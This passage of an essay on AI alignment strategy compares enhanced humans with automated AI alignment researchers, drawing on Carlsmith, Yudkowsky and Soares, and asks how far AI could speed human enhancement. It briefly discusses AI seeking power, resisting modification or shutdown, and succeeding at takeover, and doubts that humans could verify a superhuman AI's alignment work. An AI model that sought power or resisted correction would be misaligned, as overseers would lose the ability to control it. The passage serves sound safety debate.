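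Carlsmith is less reassured by human motives. The usual argument that a capable AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal applies about as strongly to people. He thinks that people feel safe around one another largely because society limits what any individual can do. There is no long record of people turning down a takeover that was likely to succeed. He also notes that humans may be fairly nice but aren't especially willing to let others modify them or shut them down. Developers put much more deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motives, so giving an AI good motives could even be easier than making a brain emulation that has them.

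This doubt is strongest for emulations, which could run fast and copy themselves, or for people far beyond the present range of human intelligence. It is weaker for the team that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A few hundred researchers somewhat smarter than von Neumann would still need salaries, laboratories and sleep, and would not have to become superintelligent. Millidge's warning about runaway growth in human intelligence therefore applies less to this plan than to Hänni's, which has no planned end.

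The main alternative to using enhanced humans for alignment research is using AI systems. Carlsmith treats enhanced humans and automated alignment researchers as two possible milestones on the way to safe superintelligence, and has more hope for the second. Automated researchers already exist in a limited form, and companies can run thousands of them. Yudkowsky and Soares counter that an AI able to solve problems beyond the best humans would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that no one could tell whether its solution was sound.

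The disagreement is largely about whether people of ordinary ability can verify an AI's alignment research. If they can, there is little reason to wait until the 2050s for enhanced people. If they can't, enhanced people could act as the reviewers in the calculation above while AI systems produced the designs. This would require fewer enhanced people than having them do all the research, but the halt would have to last just as long because the reviewers would still have to grow up.

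### AI that speeds up enhancement

AI could also speed up the human route. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest carefully targeted biotechnology AI might help with enhancement. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said if he could dictate the law, he would exempt AI that worked only on biology and had not trained on text from the internet. Carlsmith mentions a narrow "scientist AI" that could help with brain emulation.

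AI would save little time on genetic methods. If it cut the laboratory stage from five or ten years to one, a programme funded in 2027 would have its first working adults between 2048 and 2053, four to nine years earlier than without AI. A method for enhancing adults would not require waiting for children to grow up, so AI could shorten almost all of the delay. If AI reduced a ten-year project to two years, it could in principle produce enhanced researchers before 2030. This is the main way the human route could still matter if the fast AGI forecasts are right.

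AI helps most where it can check its results quickly, and enhancement offers few such checks. Business Standard reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits by proposing a circuit, getting a score from an automatic evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times as efficient as published ones. An AI could work the same way on editing accuracy or on the chemical marks that an egg needs, because laboratories can measure both within weeks. But it would have no quick way to check whether a set of 300 edits produces a wise and healthy adult.

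Methods that enhance adults can be checked sooner, since volunteers could take tests within months of receiving an implant. But these methods require a detailed understanding of how a working brain thinks, which could also help AI developers. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, similarly warns that emulation research may lead to brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation. A government that exempted biological AI from a halt would therefore have to treat neuroscience differently from genetics. AI developers can learn little about building a mind from a model that predicts the effect of a DNA edit, but a model that explains how the cortex solves problems might provide what theoretical AI research is missing.

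Yudkowsky and Soares don't think faster biotechnology would remove the need for a halt to AI development. Even if AI systems less capable than humans helped to create people much smarter than Einstein, those people probably could not design a safe superintelligence under the time pressure of a race. Someone enhanced in 2030 would enter a field where companies were already using AI to build more capable AI, and would need years to understand the problem.
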